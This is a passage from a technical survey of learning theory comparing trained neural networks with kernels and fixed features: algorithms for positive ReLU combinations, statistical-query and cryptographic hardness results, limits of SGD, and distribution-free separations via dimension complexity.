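These targets belong to a larger class, the hierarchical staircase functions. Each is a sum of products of ±1 inputs, where every product comes from multiplying a bounded number of factors, and each factor is either an input or a product already in the sum. Another example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

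The learner has one more layer than the target has levels. For the targets above, each layer first computes all products of at most two of its inputs, which are the original signs and the products that the previous layer kept. It then gives each product a weight. Training adjusts a layer's weights one at a time (coordinate descent), using gradient descent to reduce the squared error. It sets small weights to zero and drops the corresponding products. Each layer trains on fresh examples.

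Adjusting the weights one at a time also removes duplicates. For example, x₁x₂ appears in the second layer both as a product of two inputs and as a term already learned in the first layer. Whichever copy is trained first gets the full coefficient. The other then has no error left to correct, so its weight stays near zero and training drops it. Without this step, the number of duplicates would grow with each layer.

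With d = 1,024, each layer tests about 2.1 million candidates, while there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products. The proved number of examples is much less practical. It grows like d¹⁰ times powers of log d, which exceeds 10³⁴ per layer at this d with constants set to one.

Kernels fail on this class by the counting argument. The level just below the top contains two products of d/2 signs each, and the number of ways to divide the inputs into two halves is exponential in d. For a typical target, a kernel method with polynomially many examples therefore misses almost all of the variance that this level contributes.

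The lower bound for networks uses polynomials too. Ren and colleagues replace every activation in a network of fixed depth with a polynomial approximation. The degrees multiply from layer to layer, but because the depth is fixed, the total degree stays well below √d. At least a third of the target's variance lies in products of √d or more signs, and a polynomial of lower degree captures none of it. So every such network has a squared error of at least 1/16 when d is large enough, while the target has a mean square of one.

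This bound holds for polynomial width and smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, but the proof doesn't cover ReLU. The proof also requires a limit on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. With two hidden layers, that limit is a factor of d^c with c below 1/4,096, so the theorem allows a factor of 2 only when d exceeds 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The comparison is otherwise fair, because one can convert the trained deep network into a standard one, with two more layers, that satisfies the same conditions on width, activations and weights.

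## What any polynomial-time algorithm can learn from Gaussian data

The training theorems for two-layer and three-layer networks all restrict the target, for example to orthonormal directions or to polynomials in a few directions. Some of these restrictions may only make gradient descent easier to analyse. Others may be necessary for any efficient algorithm to learn the target. Studying what efficient algorithms of any kind can learn is one way to tell which are which. With unlimited computing time, polynomially many examples are enough to learn a small two-layer network on Gaussian inputs, so the number of examples is not the obstacle.

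### Positive combinations of ReLUs

For one natural class of targets, orthogonality turns out to be unnecessary. In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm for targets of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0), with i running from 1 to k.

The weights βᵢ are positive and the neurons have no biases, but the directions wᵢ are arbitrary and can even be nearly parallel or linearly dependent. The weights can differ by any ratio. The algorithm's sample size and running time are polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. With high probability, its root-mean-square error is at most ε times the root mean square of f.

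The targets of Li and colleagues belong to this class because |z| is the sum of two ReLUs. Their theorem's requirements of orthonormal directions and weights of similar size therefore come from the analysis of gradient descent, not from the difficulty of the target.

The running times of earlier algorithms grew much faster with k or 1/ε. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithm. Diakonikolas and Kane improved on it in 2020 and again in 2025. The last column below gives the slow factor for k = 100 and ε = 0.01, with unspecified constants and powers set to one.

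| Algorithm | Running time | Slow factor |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020 | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(k²)) | 10^40,000 |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020 | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^(O(log² k)) | 10⁸⁵ |
| Diakonikolas and Kane, 2025 | poly(d, k) · 2^(poly(1/ε)) | 10³⁰ |
| Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026 | poly(d, k, 1/ε) | none |

### How the algorithm finds the directions

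The algorithm first subtracts the linear part of the target, as Li and colleagues do for ReLU teachers. This leaves ½ Σᵢ βᵢ|wᵢ·x|, which does not change when any wᵢ flips sign.

Next come rough estimates of the directions. As in the tensor formula of Ge, Lee and Ma, averaging the label times the Hermite polynomials of degree 2p + 2 gives a multiple of the tensor Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ^⊗(2p+2). Multiplying this tensor by 2p copies of a probe vector u leaves a d × d matrix,

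Σᵢ βᵢ (wᵢ·u)^(2p) wᵢwᵢᵀ.

The high power magnifies small differences in overlap. Suppose there are 100 directions with equal weights, and u overlaps with w₁ twice as much as with any other. With 2p = 14, the term for w₁ is 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as large as any other term, so the other 99 terms together add up to less than 1% of it. The leading eigenvector then has an overlap of more than 0.99 with w₁. If some other directions lie close to w₁, their terms reinforce the term for w₁, so only the terms for distant directions need to be small.

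The algorithm draws probes at random because nobody knows in advance which direction each one favours. A random probe favours any given direction with at least inverse-polynomial probability. Polynomially many probes therefore produce a list that contains, for every wᵢ with a non-negligible weight, at least one vector whose overlap with wᵢ is at least 0.99 in absolute value. The list also contains many useless vectors.

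This step would be impractical with ordinary random probes. A random unit vector in k dimensions overlaps a given direction by about 1/√k, so the signal is about k^(−p), or 10⁻¹⁴ for k = 100 and p = 7. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead use complex Gaussian probes u = a + ib. In a simple case with p = 1, the contraction multiplies the estimation error by uᵀu. This factor is about d for a real Gaussian probe. For a complex one it is ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² + 2i a·b, which is of order √d because the two squared lengths nearly cancel. The advantage persists at higher orders.

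The tensors are also too large to write down. With d = 100, a tensor of order 16 has 10³² entries. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) proves a similar main result and avoids this problem by going up one order at a time. The k tensors wᵢ^⊗j span at most k dimensions. Given a basis of at most k tensors for order j − 1, adding one index gives at most kd candidates for order j. The algorithm estimates a kd × kd matrix of moments from the data and keeps the k leading eigenvectors. With k = d = 100, the largest matrix has 10,000 rows.

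### From rough directions to a predictor

To improve a candidate v that lies near some wᵢ, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs the part of wᵢ perpendicular to v. It finds this part by throwing away examples at random, with a preference for keeping those where v·x is small. The inputs that survive are still Gaussian, but squeezed along v by a factor γ. On these examples, the target is again a positive combination of ReLUs, now with directions proportional to

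wᵢ^⊥ + γ(v·wᵢ)v,

where wᵢ^⊥ is the perpendicular part. If γ is small enough, almost nothing else remains, and the rough search from before finds its direction. Moving v that way shrinks the angle to wᵢ by a constant factor. About log(k/ε) rounds make the angles small enough.

Each round multiplies the number of candidates, most of them bad, so the algorithm has to test them. For even p, the average of y·hₚ(v·x), suitably rescaled, equals

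Σᵢ βᵢ cosᵖ θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between v and wᵢ, up to sign. At p = 1,000, a direction 0.1 radians away contributes 0.7% of its weight, and one 0.2 radians away contributes about two billionths. A candidate with a negligible total is far from every important direction, and the algorithm discards it. The test remains affordable at high degree because it uses a polynomial in the single variable v·x.

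The algorithm then removes duplicates by going through the surviving candidates and keeping each one only if it is far enough from all those already kept, which leaves at most k. After the last round, a convex least-squares fit gives the coefficients. The final predictor is a linear function plus a combination of at most k absolute values.

### Labels that no positive network fits

Zheng also covers arbitrary labels with a bounded mean square. Write V for the part of the label's variance that no function of x can predict, and A for the squared distance from the average label given x to the nearest positive network with k neurons, whose output weights sum to at most one. Zheng's algorithm returns a positive ReLU network with about k log(1/ε) neurons and a loss of at most

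V + C k³ log^(9/2)(2k/ε) · A + ε,

for a constant C. If a positive network gives the average label exactly, then A is zero. The noise may then depend on the input, and a variant of the algorithm needs at most 2k neurons.

The guarantee is much weaker when the labels only roughly follow a positive network. With k = 10, ε = 0.01 and C = 1, the bound multiplies A by about 9 million. Every network in the class has a mean square of at most one half, so the bound is useful only if A is below roughly one ten-millionth.

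### What remains open for gradient descent

Neither algorithm trains a network by gradient descent on its loss. The refinement step moves vectors in small steps, but it gets their directions from high-order moments of selected examples. It is therefore still an open question whether gradient descent on the squared loss of a wide network learns every positive combination of ReLUs.

One kind of obstacle does not exist here, however. In the statistical query (SQ) model, an algorithm never sees individual examples. It chooses a function q(x, y) and receives the average of q to within a tolerance τ, where the error can be the worst possible. Estimating such an average from data takes about 1/τ² examples. In the correlational (CSQ) version, the queries must have the form y·q(x). Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using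 Gradient Descent*, explain why this version fits gradient descent on the squared loss. For a network h with weights θ, the gradient is

2·average of h(x)∇h(x) − 2·average of y∇h(x),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The first average doesn't involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it. The second is a list of correlational queries.

The 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues can learn positive combinations using only correlational queries, so no CSQ lower bound can show that gradient descent cannot learn them. If gradient descent does fail on some of them, the cause must be the particular path it takes through weight space.

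Some evidence suggests that this path can be a problem for small learners. In *Beyond Overparameterization*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study learners with the same number of neurons as the teacher and the activation z⁴. For the teacher ½x₁⁴ + ½x₃⁴, which has positive weights and orthogonal directions, they construct one case with a local minimum that is not global. Another case has a point where the loss starts to fall only at fourth order, so gradient descent would leave it very slowly. They do not show that training from a random start reaches such points, and a learner with many spare neurons might avoid them. Their positive result uses a different algorithm, which queries the target's value at inputs it selects.

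### Why mixed signs are harder

If output weights can be negative, neurons can cancel each other's most visible traces. The 2020 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses a target with 2k ReLUs whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle and whose output weights alternate between +1 and −1. For k = 4, opposite neurons combine into absolute values, and the target is

F = |z₁| + |z₂| − |z₁ + z₂|/√2 − |z₁ − z₂|/√2,

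where z₁ and z₂ are the projections of x on two perpendicular hidden directions.

The first two terms alone would be easy to learn, because their degree-2 part is a multiple of z₁² + z₂² − 2, which reveals the hidden plane. But the last two terms have the same degree-2 part with the opposite sign, so it cancels. The odd degrees vanish because F is even, so the lowest informative degree is 4. Adding neurons raises this degree. Rotating the plane by π/k reverses the sign of F, and a polynomial of degree below k can't oscillate that fast around a circle, so any such polynomial is uncorrelated with F.

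This cancellation is impossible with positive weights, because every neuron then contributes positively to the degree-2 part, which is a multiple of Σᵢ βᵢ(wᵢwᵢᵀ). The 2020 algorithm for positive weights uses the leading eigenvectors of this matrix to find the relevant subspace, then searches through the networks in it. This search is why the running time has k² in the exponent.

To turn the cancellation into a lower bound, one hides the plane in a random position in d-dimensional space. Two random planes overlap by only about 1/√d, and the copies of F on them have a correlation of at most about (1/√d)^k. One can choose exponentially many planes whose pairwise overlaps are about 1/√d. The rest of the proof resembles the counting argument for kernels. By Bessel's inequality, a query function with mean square one has a correlation above τ with fewer than 1/τ² of M orthonormal targets. The answer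 "zero" is valid for all the others, so an algorithm needs about Mτ² queries to rule out every target.

Unlike the kernel argument, this one allows each query to depend on earlier answers, so it also covers methods that learn features, provided that the errors in the answers can be adversarial. By the theorem, a CSQ algorithm needs either queries with tolerance d^(−Ω(k)) or exponentially many queries, about 2^(d^Ω(1)), to bring the error below a small constant. A tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)) corresponds to d^(Ω(k)) examples. Known algorithms for mixed signs take (dk/ε)^(O(k)) time, so they too are polynomial only for a fixed number of neurons.

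Goel and colleagues found a different hard family at the same time. They pick k of the d coordinates and use m = 2^k neurons, one for each pattern of signs on those coordinates, with the product of the signs as its output weight. For k = 2 and ReLU neurons, the target is

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

Flipping the sign of x₁ or x₂ flips the sign of the output, so targets on different sets of coordinates are exactly orthogonal. With d = 100 and k = 10, each target has 1,024 neurons, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible targets. Learning them to an inverse polynomial error takes d^(Ω(log m)) correlational queries, even at a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(log m)). In a small test with 14 inputs and a target of 128 tanh neurons, gradient descent on a 640-neuron network fitted 6,000 training examples almost perfectly, but its error on new inputs stayed high.

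### Queries that use more than correlations

These two families are hard only for algorithms that use the label linearly. For the target F, squaring the labels helps just as it did for h₄. Since F grows in proportion to the distance from the origin within the hidden plane, F² is larger on average when z₁² + z₂² is large. The average of y²(xxᵀ − I) is therefore a positive multiple of the projection onto the plane, and roughly d examples are enough to find the plane. Learning F is then a two-dimensional problem. For the ReLU version of the other family, the same calculation identifies the k coordinates.

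The choice of loss can have a similar effect. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, study targets that depend on a few unknown coordinates out of d. One of their examples, on random signs, is

x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

Finding the four coordinates takes about d³ queries with gradients of the squared loss, as in the CSQ model, but only about d with gradients of the absolute error, as in the full SQ model. The derivative of the absolute error is the sign of the prediction minus the label, which is not linear in the label. A CSQ lower bound is therefore evidence about training with the squared loss on fresh data. It can fail for another loss or, as the theorems on reused batches show, when the same data is used differently.

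When labels are only +1 or −1, their square is always 1, so squaring them gives no information and the distinction disappears. Any query q(x, y) is the sum of a function of x alone and y times another function of x. Goel and colleagues use this to prove a bound for all SQ algorithms. They pass the output of their hard networks through an odd function with values between −1 and 1, such as tanh, and use the result to set the probability of each label. Finding a classifier that beats guessing by even an inverse polynomial amount then takes d^(Ω(log m)) queries at tolerance d^(−Ω(log m)).

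### Hardness for every efficient algorithm

For three-layer networks, the limits also apply to algorithms that use more than correlational queries. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, consider ReLU targets of polynomial size with polynomially bounded weights, Gaussian inputs and exact labels. They prove that no statistical query (SQ) algorithm reaches every inverse polynomial loss with polynomially many queries of inverse polynomial tolerance. They also show that any polynomial-time algorithm for this task, SQ or not, would give a quasipolynomial-time attack on Learning with Rounding, a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard.

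The proof hides a hard function of random bits inside a network on Gaussian inputs, using a technique of Daniely and Vardi:

1. Treat the sign of each Gaussian coordinate as a random bit. A few ReLUs can read off the sign unless the coordinate is close to zero.
2. Add a part that forces the output to zero whenever some coordinate is too close to zero. This part is the same for every hidden function.
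3. Given examples of the hidden function on bits, attach a random size to each bit and compute the network's label. This turns them into Gaussian examples for the network.

An algorithm that learns such networks would therefore also learn the function of bits. Daniely and Vardi needed three hidden layers for this, and Chen and colleagues reduced the number to two. For the SQ bound, the hidden function is a parity, the product of an unknown set of signs. Three-layer networks include such targets, so every positive theorem about three-layer networks has to exclude some of them. The theorems on functions learned in stages do this by fixing a particular structure.

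A learner that can choose its inputs can efficiently learn two-layer networks, even with mixed signs and biases. But Chen and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks of some larger fixed depth are hard to learn even when the learner chooses its inputs.

The strongest hardness result for two-layer networks assumes noisy labels. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) covers networks with biases and output weights of both signs, when the labels contain independent Gaussian noise of inverse polynomial size. If continuous learning with errors, a lattice-based problem, is hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these networks even weakly. The proof starts from a single periodic neuron, a wave along one hidden direction, and transfers its hardness to ReLU networks. Biases help because ReLUs with different offsets can add up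 to a wave, as in the kernel lower bound of Yehudai and Shamir.

| Result | Targets on Gaussian inputs | Algorithms excluded | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Two layers, mixed signs, no biases, no noise | Polynomial-time CSQ, for inverse polynomial error | None |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | 2k ReLUs with alternating signs, no biases, k growing with d | Polynomial-time CSQ, for a small constant error | None |
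| Chen and colleagues | Three layers, no noise | Polynomial-time SQ, for inverse polynomial loss | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Three layers, no noise | All polynomial-time algorithms, for inverse polynomial loss | Learning with Rounding is hard |
| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | Two layers, mixed signs, biases, small Gaussian noise | All polynomial-time algorithms, even for weak learning | Continuous learning with errors is hard |

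Correlational methods can't efficiently learn all two-layer networks with mixed signs and no biases, but nobody knows whether some other polynomial-time algorithm can.

### Bounds on SGD itself

A query lower bound is only indirect evidence about SGD, because SGD's errors come from random examples, not an adversary. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives a simple case where the SQ prediction is badly wrong. The input is d random signs, and the label is the sign at one fixed coordinate. About log d examples identify that coordinate, and SGD on a suitable two-layer network finds it in about log d steps. But an SQ algorithm that queries whole vectors, as a gradient step does, can need τ²d/2 queries if the answers have errors of length up to τ. With a million coordinates and τ = 0.1, that is 5,000 queries. The gap arises because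 an adversary can put the entire error on the coordinate that matters, while sampling noise spreads over all of them.

An unconditional lower bound for SGD on every possible network would prove that P ≠ NP, as Goel and colleagues point out, because SGD on a specially built network can imitate any polynomial-time algorithm (Abbe and Sandon, 2020). Barzilai and Shamir avoid this obstacle by assuming that the gradients are well behaved, which excludes such networks.

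Their argument is easiest to follow for one neuron. Each example changes its weight vector w by a multiple of the input, −ηaₜxₜ, where the number aₜ depends on the loss and on the input. The dependence on the input creates a small systematic pull towards a hidden direction u. If the aₜ were constants, w would perform a random walk with no preferred direction, and its cosine with u would stay near 1/√d. For a target with information exponent k, the pull is so weak at first that it takes about d^(k−1) steps to outweigh the random movement, as in the earlier estimate for a single neuron.

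The hard part is to show that this comparison still holds for the real aₜ. Barzilai and Shamir prove that it does if the largest possible value of aₜ² is at most a moderate multiple of its average, so that a few rare examples can't dominate the walk. They prove this condition for two-layer networks with common activations such as ReLU and any width polynomial in d. For deeper networks, they have to assume it, and the first layer must be much narrower than d.

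The resulting bound of about d^(k−1) steps (about d if k = 1) has the same exponent as the bound Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved for SGD with fixed-length weight vectors and very small steps. This theorem lets the weights move freely and allows step sizes as large as about 1/√d. But it covers only the correlation loss with one fresh example per step, and it requires a bounded target, which excludes polynomials and the alternating ReLU target F.

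By the same method, SGD provably fails on the target sin(u·x), where u has length √d, even though lattice algorithms can recover u in polynomial time when the labels contain no noise. If d is large enough and the step size is at most 1/d, the loss of a two-layer network of polynomial width stays exponentially close to its initial value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps of SGD. This holds even if the network uses sine activations, so that a single neuron could represent the target exactly.

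## Does the advantage survive when the inputs can have any distribution?

Most of the theorems assume a particular input distribution, usually Gaussian vectors, points on a sphere or random signs. Images and text follow none of these, and as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, there may be no simple model that describes real inputs. A proof for Gaussian inputs can also depend on a mathematical convenience, such as the way the squared loss splits into Hermite degrees. In distribution-free learning, a single algorithm must reach a small error on every input distribution, without being given the distribution in advance.

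Requiring a network to learn under every input distribution is much stronger than requiring it to learn under a particular one. For example, gradient descent has great difficulty learning a product of signs when all inputs are equally likely, but the task becomes much easier when each sign is +1 more often than −1. Kernel methods would also have to learn under every distribution, so it isn't obvious whether networks keep their advantage.

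### Dimension complexity

The dimension complexity of a class of ±1-valued targets is the smallest number p of fixed features φ(x) such that, for every target in the class, some weights w make the sign of w·φ(x) equal the target on every input. With such features, learning the class under any distribution reduces to finding a linear classifier in p dimensions, which efficient algorithms can do. A fixed-feature method can therefore succeed if the dimension complexity is low and the features are easy to compute.

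Suppose the input is a whole number from 1 to 10, and each target is +1 on some interval from a to b and −1 elsewhere. There are 55 such targets, and each has a weighted sum of the three features 1, x and x² whose sign matches it, because (x − a + ½)(b + ½ − x) is positive exactly on the interval. Two features are too few, because they would place the ten inputs in a plane, where lines through the origin can label them in at most 20 ways. The dimension complexity is therefore 3.

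For inputs made of d signs, products of those signs have dimension complexity exponential in d, although Gaussian elimination learns them quickly.

### Does the NTK need a head start?

In most earlier separations, the kernel method does worse than the network but still much better than guessing. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021), Malach, Kamath and colleagues ask whether gradient descent can succeed where the NTK does no better than guessing.

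The labels are ±1 and the loss is half the squared error, so always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5. A predictor's edge is how far its loss falls below 0.5. Each gradient may be off by up to τ in any direction. If C bounds the combined size of the network's output and its gradient, averaging over n examples makes τ about C/√n.

Suppose the untrained network outputs zero on every input. If gradient descent then reaches a small loss whatever the errors in its gradients, the NTK at the starting weights has an edge of at least

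τ²/(2C²),

or at least the network's own edge if that is smaller. The proof is short. If the true gradient at the start were shorter than τ, zero would be an acceptable estimate of it, and gradient descent might never move. So the gradient has length at least τ. The linearised model has the same gradient at the start, and a step of length s along it lowers the loss by at least sτ − s²C²/2. Choosing s = τ/C² gives the stated edge.

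With n examples per gradient, the guaranteed edge is only about 1/(2n). Malach and colleagues show that the true edge can be tiny. In their example, the label is the product of k = log₂ d of the d input signs. Most inputs are uniform, but a small fraction α are biased so that every sign has mean ½. This bias gives each of the k signs in the product a correlation of α/2^(k−1) with the label, four times that of any other sign. One gradient step identifies these k signs, and a specially built network then outputs their product with zero loss. No kernel with polynomially many features has an edge much above α/2, and α can be any inverse polynomial in d.

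Even this small guarantee disappears if the untrained network's output is not zero. In another example, a fraction 1 − α of the inputs are uniformly random signs, and their label is the product of the signs in an arbitrary subset. The remaining examples have random labels, and their input marks the subset with +1 in its positions and −1 elsewhere. A kernel chosen before seeing the inputs has an edge of at most 2^(−Ω(d)) unless it has exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. But if the network starts by predicting −1 everywhere, its errors all have the same sign, so its gradient depends on the average input. One gradient step finds the subset, and the final loss is at most α.

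The advantage here comes from information in the inputs that a fixed kernel can't use, since a kernel designed with knowledge of the input distribution would have at least a polynomially small edge. Gradient descent also depends on that information and would fail on the same products if all the inputs were uniform. So neither example shows distribution-free learning.

### What SGD can learn under every distribution

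In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) start by assuming that minibatch SGD succeeds on every distribution. SGD trains a network with p weights for T steps, clipping each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and rounding it to roughly the nearest multiple of c. Each batch contains at least about log(Tp)/c² examples, which keeps the sampling error below the rounding error.

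If this procedure reaches a loss of at most 1/10 for every target in a class and every input distribution, then linear combinations of random features can approximate most of the targets, using a number of features polynomial in Tp/c². "Most" is measured under a prior, which can be any probability distribution over the targets, and the features may depend on that prior.

The proof has four steps:

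1. Each entry of each rounded gradient is the answer to one statistical query, so SGD is an SQ algorithm with Tp queries.
2. An SQ algorithm can succeed on every distribution only if the class never contains many targets that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. The largest such number, N, is at most of order Tp/c².
3. Draw another target g from the prior and one labelled example (x, f(x)) of the true target f. To predict f at a new input z, use g(z) if g was right at x, and −g(z) if it was wrong. On average, this beats a coin toss by at least about N^(−8).
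4. Boosting, a standard method for combining many weak predictors, turns such predictions into an accurate weighted vote.

The random features are therefore other targets drawn from the prior, since the weights of the vote can account for the signs. The proof requires about N²⁴ features. With constants set to one, a run of 1,000 steps on 1,000 weights with c = 1 would give a bound of 10¹⁴⁴ features.

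The theorem depends on the rounding because, with sufficiently precise gradients, SGD on a specially built network can learn products of signs by simulating Gaussian elimination, which random features cannot match. Karchmer and Malach interpret their result to mean that, with ordinary noisy gradients, a network can do much better than random features on typical targets only if the input distribution is favourable.

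### The 2026 open problem

The theorem does not cover the few targets outside "most", or the exact representation of a target. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed two stronger questions at the learning-theory conference COLT. The first is whether every class that an SQ algorithm can learn under all distributions has low dimension complexity. The second is whether a linear model can learn anything that SGD on a "benign" network learns under every input distribution.

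The word "benign" excludes networks built to imitate other algorithms. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system for learning theory, gives a quantitative version of the second question. If SGD trains a fully connected ReLU network with S weights for T steps, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times TS? The system obtained only partial results on both questions.

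In September 2026, Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, answered the SQ question in the negative. The input consists of m³ bits in m blocks of m² bits each. A target has one AND condition per block, which requires some of the block's bits to be 1 and others to be 0. The label is +1 if at least one of the ANDs is true. With m = 2 there are eight bits in two blocks, and a target might be

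(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₆ and x₇).

An earlier theorem of Razborov and Sherstov implies that this class has a dimension complexity of at least 2^(cm) for a positive constant c.

To learn the class, Patel first looks for a predictor that is slightly better than guessing. If the two labels are about equally common, some block's AND must be true on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. That AND is correct on every negative input and on the positive inputs where it is true, so its accuracy is at least 1/2 + 1/(5m). An algorithm published in 2025 by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren finds a predictor nearly as good as the best AND on v bits, using about 2^(v^(1/3)) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting then reduces the error to 0.01.

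Each block has m² bits, so the search takes about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, far below the dimension complexity when m is large. This argument depends on knowing the division into blocks, because the same search over all m³ bits at once would take about 2^m queries, and the gap would disappear.

### How one gradient step makes a neuron count

A month later, Barzilai (2026) proved in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. The network also has m blocks. Each neuron receives the bits of one block and their negations, so exactly m² of its 2m² inputs equal 1.

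Training begins with one step on the hidden layer. For each example in a batch, the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to every hidden bias and computes the gradient of the logistic loss. It then changes each hidden weight and bias by exactly 1 in the direction that reduces the loss, or leaves it unchanged if the gradient is zero.

Because of the noise, a neuron may be active on only a few of the examples. If those examples are all positive and the neuron's output weight is positive, the step adds 1 to the weight of each input that equals 1 in at least one of them and leaves the other weights unchanged.

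Suppose a block has four bits, its AND is "x₁ and not x₃", and the neuron is active only on two examples, in which this block reads 1001 and 1100. Both examples satisfy the AND, and together they contain every bit value except the two that would violate it, x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1. On a new input, apart from a small contribution from its random starting weights, the neuron now computes its starting bias plus a constant, minus the number of these violating values in the block. That number is zero for 1000, which satisfies the AND, and two for 0110, which does not.

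In general, a few examples leave out some harmless values as well, so the neuron's count is too high. Barzilai shows that a suitable choice of examples limits this overcounting. The selection starts empty, so the counter includes all 2m² values. As long as the batch contains an example that satisfies the AND but has a count above a cutoff r, that example is added to the selection. Each addition removes more than r values from the counter, so the process ends after at most 2m²/r additions. Inputs that satisfy the AND but have a count above r are then rare, both in the batch and, with high probability, under the distribution it came from. This argument works for any input distribution. With m = 1,000 and r = 10,000, it selects at most 199 examples from a batch whose size is polynomial in m.

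The noise, rather than gradient descent, determines at random which examples each neuron gets, so the layer has to be wide enough for some neurons to get the right ones by chance. The step is therefore more like a random search over small groups of examples than a gradual improvement of features. The features still depend on the labels, because the useful neurons respond only to positive examples.

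### From counters to a classifier

The second stage freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights by SGD on fresh examples, which is a convex problem. The proof must still show that good output weights exist. For each block, the network needs a function that is close to 1 when the AND is true and close to 0 otherwise. Twice the sum of these functions, minus 1, then has the right sign.

The construction of this function combines counters with different biases so that the output is zero whenever the count exceeds r. For counts up to r, it uses a polynomial in the number of violations that equals 1 at zero violations and stays close to 0 from 1 to r. A Chebyshev polynomial of degree about √r, up to a logarithmic factor, does this. The small random starting weights, which the sign step leaves in place, provide the features for this polynomial.

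Both parts require exponential width. Ignoring logarithms, finding the right examples by luck contributes m²/r to the exponent, and the polynomial contributes √r. A higher cutoff makes the search cheaper and the polynomial more expensive. The two are equal when r = m^(4/3), and both are then m^(2/3). The total training time is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

for an expected classification error of ε, while the dimension complexity is at least 2^(cm).

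### What "efficient" means here

This training time is not polynomial in the input dimension. With d = m³ input bits, it grows roughly like exp(d^(2/9)), while the number of fixed features needed grows at least like exp(d^(1/3)), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponents. The network is therefore efficient only compared with the fixed features. For any sufficiently large time budget R, setting m to about (log R)^(4/3) lets training finish within R operations. An exact linear representation then needs at least R^(c′(log R)^(1/3)) features for some positive constant c′, which grows faster than any fixed power of R.

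Patel gets a polynomial bound by embedding the class in a longer input. When only about (log n)^(9/2) of the n input bits matter, the number of queries is polynomial in n, but the dimension complexity still grows faster than any polynomial in n.

The gap appears only for enormous inputs. With the constants in both exponents set to one and ε = 0.1, m^(2/3) log²(m/ε) falls below m only when m exceeds about 70 million, which means inputs of more than 10²³ bits. The constant in the proof's exponent for the width is at least 960³, or nearly 900 million, so the proof guarantees a gap only for much larger inputs still.

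The training also differs from ordinary practice in several ways:

- The network's blocks match the blocks of the target, so the network does not have to discover which bits belong together.
- Every neuron has its own random noise on every example in the first batch, and the proof needs this noise to select examples.
- The hidden layer takes a single sign step and then stays fixed.

Barzilai considers this a natural gradient-based algorithm and considers the open problem settled. That seems reasonable for the original wording, which asks only for a "benign" network. The theorem does not cover the stricter version, with a fully connected network and plain SGD. Barzilai leaves open whether SGD without added noise can achieve a similar separation.

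### Why the theorems are compatible

Karchmer and Malach prove that random features can do nearly as well as distribution-free SGD, while Barzilai proves that fixed features cannot match a trained network. These results are compatible because Karchmer and Malach allow the features a small error and let them fail on a few targets. Barzilai's result uses dimension complexity, which requires the right label on every input for every target in the class.

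Patel's algorithm limits how many nearly uncorrelated targets this class can contain, so Karchmer and Malach's argument applies directly. For any prior over the targets, about exp(m^(2/3)) random features approximate most of them, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. This number is polynomial in the bound on the network's training time, so the superpolynomial gap disappears for typical targets.

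The advantage might disappear for all targets too. Karchmer and Malach describe an earlier class on n bits whose dimension complexity is at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))), even though about n⁴/ε random features can approximate every target in it with error ε. Barzilai allows the network error ε but requires the fixed features to be exact. Neither Patel nor Barzilai proves a lower bound for features allowed the same error as the network, which would be stronger evidence of an advantage.

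The residual-network theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li makes the more even comparison, because its training guarantee and its kernel bound both concern the squared loss. The training guarantee holds for every input distribution, but it only brings the loss down to a small fixed value. The kernel bound uses one simple type of distribution, which is enough to show that a method does not work for every distribution. Only the kernel bound assumes a specific input distribution, although Barzilai's paper groups the whole theorem with results that do.

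The gap in Allen-Zhu and Li's result is only polynomial, whereas Barzilai's exceeds every polynomial. Their result doesn't conflict with Karchmer and Malach's theorem, which covers ±1 labels and guarantees only a small constant error. Allen-Zhu and Li's kernels fail to reach a much smaller error, which requires learning the weak composite part of the target.

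## Experiments: simulations of the theorems and comparisons on real data

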